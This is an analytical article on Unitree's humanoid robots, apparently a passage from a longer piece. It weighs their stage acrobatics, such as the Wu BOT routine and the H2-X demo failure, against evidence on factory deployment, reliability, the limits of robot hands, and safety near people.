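On 8 September, a squad of Unitree humanoids performed a martial arts routine with Chinese dancers on the television show *America's Got Talent*. People's Daily Online's *Unitree robots dazzle America's Got Talent with martial arts* (2026) covers the event in one sentence and does not give the number of robots or mention any faults. The performance shows that the company could take a kung fu act abroad and adapt it to another stage and cast. However, it adds little to the reliability calculation because the difficulty of the moves and the number of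 attempts are unknown.

The best-documented failure came six weeks later and involved the H2-X, a humanoid for security and rescue work that Unitree unveiled on 21 October. In the launch video, it kicked in a car door, lifted the front of a car and flipped off a platform about four metres high. The day after the launch, at a conference in Hangzhou that Unitree co-hosted, an H2-X failed to land a side flip and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). The technology outlet Bianews (2026) reports that the robot toppled sideways as it landed and that one lower leg came off at the joint. Unitree had not explained the accident when either report appeared.

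By calculation, the stunt in the video involved a much harder landing than the side flip. A robot whose centre of mass falls four metres lands at almost 9 m/s, with about 12 times the energy of an ordinary flip landing at 2.5 m/s. But being strong enough for a good landing gives a robot limited protection in a bad one. A knee motor can yield when the knee bends forwards or backwards, but a sideways landing puts the load through bolts, bearings and housings that cannot give way. It is also possible that the joint failed first and caused the fall.

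The accident shows that a live flip by a Unitree robot could still go badly wrong eight months after the gala. It also shows that a company video is a poor guide to a live attempt, even one made the next day by a robot that Unitree had promoted for its resistance to impacts. But one accident to a different, newly launched model can't provide a failure rate for the gala's G1s.

### The case for movement first

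Wang Xingxing argues that acrobatics are a step towards useful work. Wang told Cheng's interviewer that a robot has to move well before it can do a job, and that Unitree can then improve its intelligence so it can carry out tasks. Wang also described fast running and cluster control as practical technologies that will help large groups of robots work together.

The argument that the routine's skills carry over to work off the stage is most convincing for localization and group control. A warehouse poses many of the same problems as the gala stage. People and trolleys block a robot's view, identical shelves make it hard to work out where the robot is, and robots have to cross paths without colliding. A system that can recover its position after a somersault should also be able to handle a bump from a trolley. Balance should carry over too, especially to stairs, rubble and wet floors.

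Zhong Xinlong doubted that the gala robots could cope in an unfamiliar home, but he told Huanqiu that Wu BOT was a demanding "road test" of martial arts, parkour and group coordination for industry, emergencies and public safety. Jiang Lei, chief scientist at a national humanoid robot centre, said leading Chinese companies already had many real orders, including some for robots to replace people at oil, chemical and radioactive sites. A slow robot can be worth buying for such sites because it keeps people out of danger.

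The case for such agility is weaker on an ordinary factory floor. 新民周刊 reports that wheeled robots from AgiBot, one of Unitree's Chinese rivals, already work in factories at close to 70% to 80% of human ability, and that wheels are cheaper and more efficient in orderly surroundings. These robots don't need to balance on two feet or land backflips. Wang is right that a robot has to reach its workplace and stay upright there, but on flat floors this is easier than the work itself.

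### Why hands are a separate problem

Liu Shaoshan expects progress in robotic hands to decide whether robots enter everyday work, because most of the value of human labour comes from what people do with their hands. Liu says a robot needs touch, force control and a trained policy that work together reliably, at low cost and in every unit, and another display of whole-body movement would not bring this closer.

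This is partly because of how robots learn. Fu Zipeng, an AI researcher at Stanford, says in Caixin's *China's Humanoid Robot Boom Faces Reality Check* (2026) that engineers can train walking and running in simulation, but grasping and similar skills rely on real-world data. A simulator needs only a few facts about the ground to model a footstep, but it needs the accurate shape, stiffness and friction of both parts to model fingers pushing a plug into a socket, because small errors can change whether the plug goes in or jams.

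Unitree would find it hard to train robots for manual work the way it trained them for Wu BOT. It could run hundreds of millions of simulated somersaults in days, but it cannot collect real handling data nearly that fast. According to its prospectus, by the end of 2025 it had not yet started gathering real-world data or training robots in factories on a large scale. The company said it would spend more on both.

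Stephanie Zhan, an investor at Sequoia Capital, said in Fortune (2025) that many robots that look impressive doing a backflip still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. She was applying to robots a point that the computer scientist Hans Moravec and others made in the late 1980s, that computers did well on intelligence tests and badly at things small children can do.

Goldman Sachs considered the robots' AI ability unproven after such a rehearsed show, but still forecast that humanoid shipments worldwide would grow from 15,000–20,000 in 2025 to 51,000 in 2026, Deep News reports. The bank expected much of that growth to come from security patrols and customer service in places like hotels, museums and car showrooms, where robots need to move around but do little with their fingers.

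Liu Hong of Fudan University also sees a gap between the stage and open settings. For robots to be widely used, Liu says, they still have to run stably in real workplaces, earn enough to pay for themselves and keep getting cheaper.

Unitree concedes much of this in its prospectus, which lists the limited ability of AI models to handle new situations and the weaknesses of robot hands. It adds that battery life, computing speed and durability are not yet proven at scale. Companies have to list risks when they sell shares, so the prospectus leans towards caution, but outside researchers identified the same weaknesses.

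### How far factory work had got by late 2026

Unitree has promoted humanoids for assembly and for moving materials in car factories since 2024. On the night of the gala, Wang told Cheng's interviewer that mass deployment had not happened because factories compare robots with human workers, and robots are still less efficient in many cases.

Little had changed six months later. In Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter Factories?* (2026), Wang said that Unitree's robots in car plants did only simple assembly, worked less efficiently than people and needed retraining for each new task. The retraining matters as much as the efficiency. A gala team can spend three months preparing for one performance, but a plant that changes its product every few weeks would have to prepare its robots again each time.

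The article also cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Entertainment and performance accounted for 33.6% of them (about 7,400 robots), manufacturing for 12.8% (about 2,800), and warehousing and logistics for 4.9% (about 1,100). Entertainment and performance was therefore a bigger market than factory and warehouse work combined, and Wu BOT was directly relevant evidence for that market.

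On 13 February, three days before the gala, Unitree released a video of a humanoid assembling robots in the company's own factory and called it "an actual deployment". The prospectus is more modest. It describes tests of the company's AI model in pilot settings, including that factory, and states that Unitree had not yet used the model at scale in its products. *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever* (Chen, 2026) describes a visit in early November, when one or two automated lines were making motors and people at winding machines filled the rest of the floor.

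Chen is an entrepreneur who argues that Western companies will build the machines that make robots, so his article is not a neutral source. Even so, there may be an economic reason for the slow pace. By the article's figures, labour made up about 8% of Unitree's cost of making robots in 2025, so even robots that halved the labour bill would cut the total by only about 4%. Chen estimates that labour would be about 40% of the cost at American wages, which would give an American factory a much stronger reason to buy the same robot.

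Chen also cites Unitree's answers to the Shanghai stock exchange. According to those answers, factories and other industrial work brought in less than 5% of the company's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and research and education brought in about three quarters. Those figures predate the gala, but in August 2026 Wang told investors that demand was still concentrated in research, education and commercial consumption.

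Other companies reported similar difficulties. Caixin reported in March that humanoids from the Chinese manufacturer UBTech worked at about 30% of a skilled worker's efficiency, with over 90% accuracy, and that the company aimed for 80% efficiency by 2027. Wang Qian, chief executive of X Square Robot, said no developer had yet built a robot that gave customers a positive return in any single use.

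Factory work requires more reliability than a stage routine. A robot doing a 30-second job repeats it 960 times in an eight-hour shift. At 90% accuracy, 96 of those attempts fail and someone has to correct them. At the 99.98% that would give Wu BOT good odds of a clean run, a failure happens about once every five shifts. The gala robots had to maintain their rate for a few minutes, with fresh batteries and engineers nearby, while a factory robot has to do so day after day, on parts that are never in exactly the same place.

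A factory robot that fumbles a part can often pick it up again, but a robot that under-rotates a flip on stage has no second chance. If each attempt works 80% of the time and a failure does no damage, the robot succeeds within two attempts 96% of the time and within three 99.2% of the time. Retries take time, though, and the robots were already behind on speed.

On a slide that Chen saw, Unitree defines the breakthrough or "ChatGPT moment" for robots as the point when they succeed 80% of the time at 80% of tasks new to them. That would be a remarkable advance in handling new tasks, but the robots would still be far less reliable than they were at the gala. A robot that got each step right 80% of the time would finish a ten-step job without an error only 11% of the time.

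In August, Wang said that moment was at least two to three years away and might take ten. By 22 October, the day the H2-X lost its leg, he was saying it could come as early as 2027, according to Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026). Chen's hosts described an early sign of it that Chen had not seen, in which a G1 running OpenAI's GPT-6 slowly fetched Wang a bottle of water from another room.

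The latest figures come from a 26 November conference covered in Gasgoo's *Unitree's Wang Xingxing* (2026). Wang predicted that China could be making more robots than cars within five to ten years. But Wang said Chinese companies, including Unitree, were mostly still deploying robots in the thousands across production lines and commercial services, and that larger numbers would take a great deal of engineering as well as better technology.

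### Children on stage and workers on the floor

In Wu BOT, children fought the robots with staffs at close range. Marina Yue Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney argues that this made the routine a test of precise movement and safety. She is right in one sense, because a robot that strayed half a metre could have hurt someone.

A 35-kilogram G1 running at 4 m/s has 280 joules of kinetic energy. Even if it started to brake a fifth of a second after detecting a child in its path, it would travel at least 1.8 metres before stopping. A tall robot is a hazard even when standing still, because it can fall over. If an H2 toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground 1.82 metres from its feet at about 7 m/s. If it stumbled or had an arm outstretched, it could hit someone more than two metres away.

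The students spent much of the act well inside such distances. They were protected mostly by preparation, because they knew where each robot would be on each beat and the robots were trained to be there. The directors also restricted the riskier machine more tightly. The 70-kilogram H2 took a young performer's hands only in a slow closing scene, while the much smaller G1s did the fighting.

Workers can't rehearse a whole shift with a robot. A factory can put the robot behind a fence, but the main attraction of a humanoid is that it can work in spaces built for people. The factory can also slow the robot down. A G1 moving at 1 m/s has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 4 m/s, but it also gets less done, and efficiency is already the factories' main complaint. Emergency stops are difficult too. A robot arm bolted to the floor can brake and hold its position, but a humanoid that loses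 power collapses and can hit anyone next to it, so it needs time to crouch or sit down first.

Showing that a robot is safe enough for this takes far more evidence than showing that it can perform. A run of 59 performances is enough to establish that the act is reliable, but if one performance in 100 injured somebody, a run of that length would still pass without an injury more often than not.
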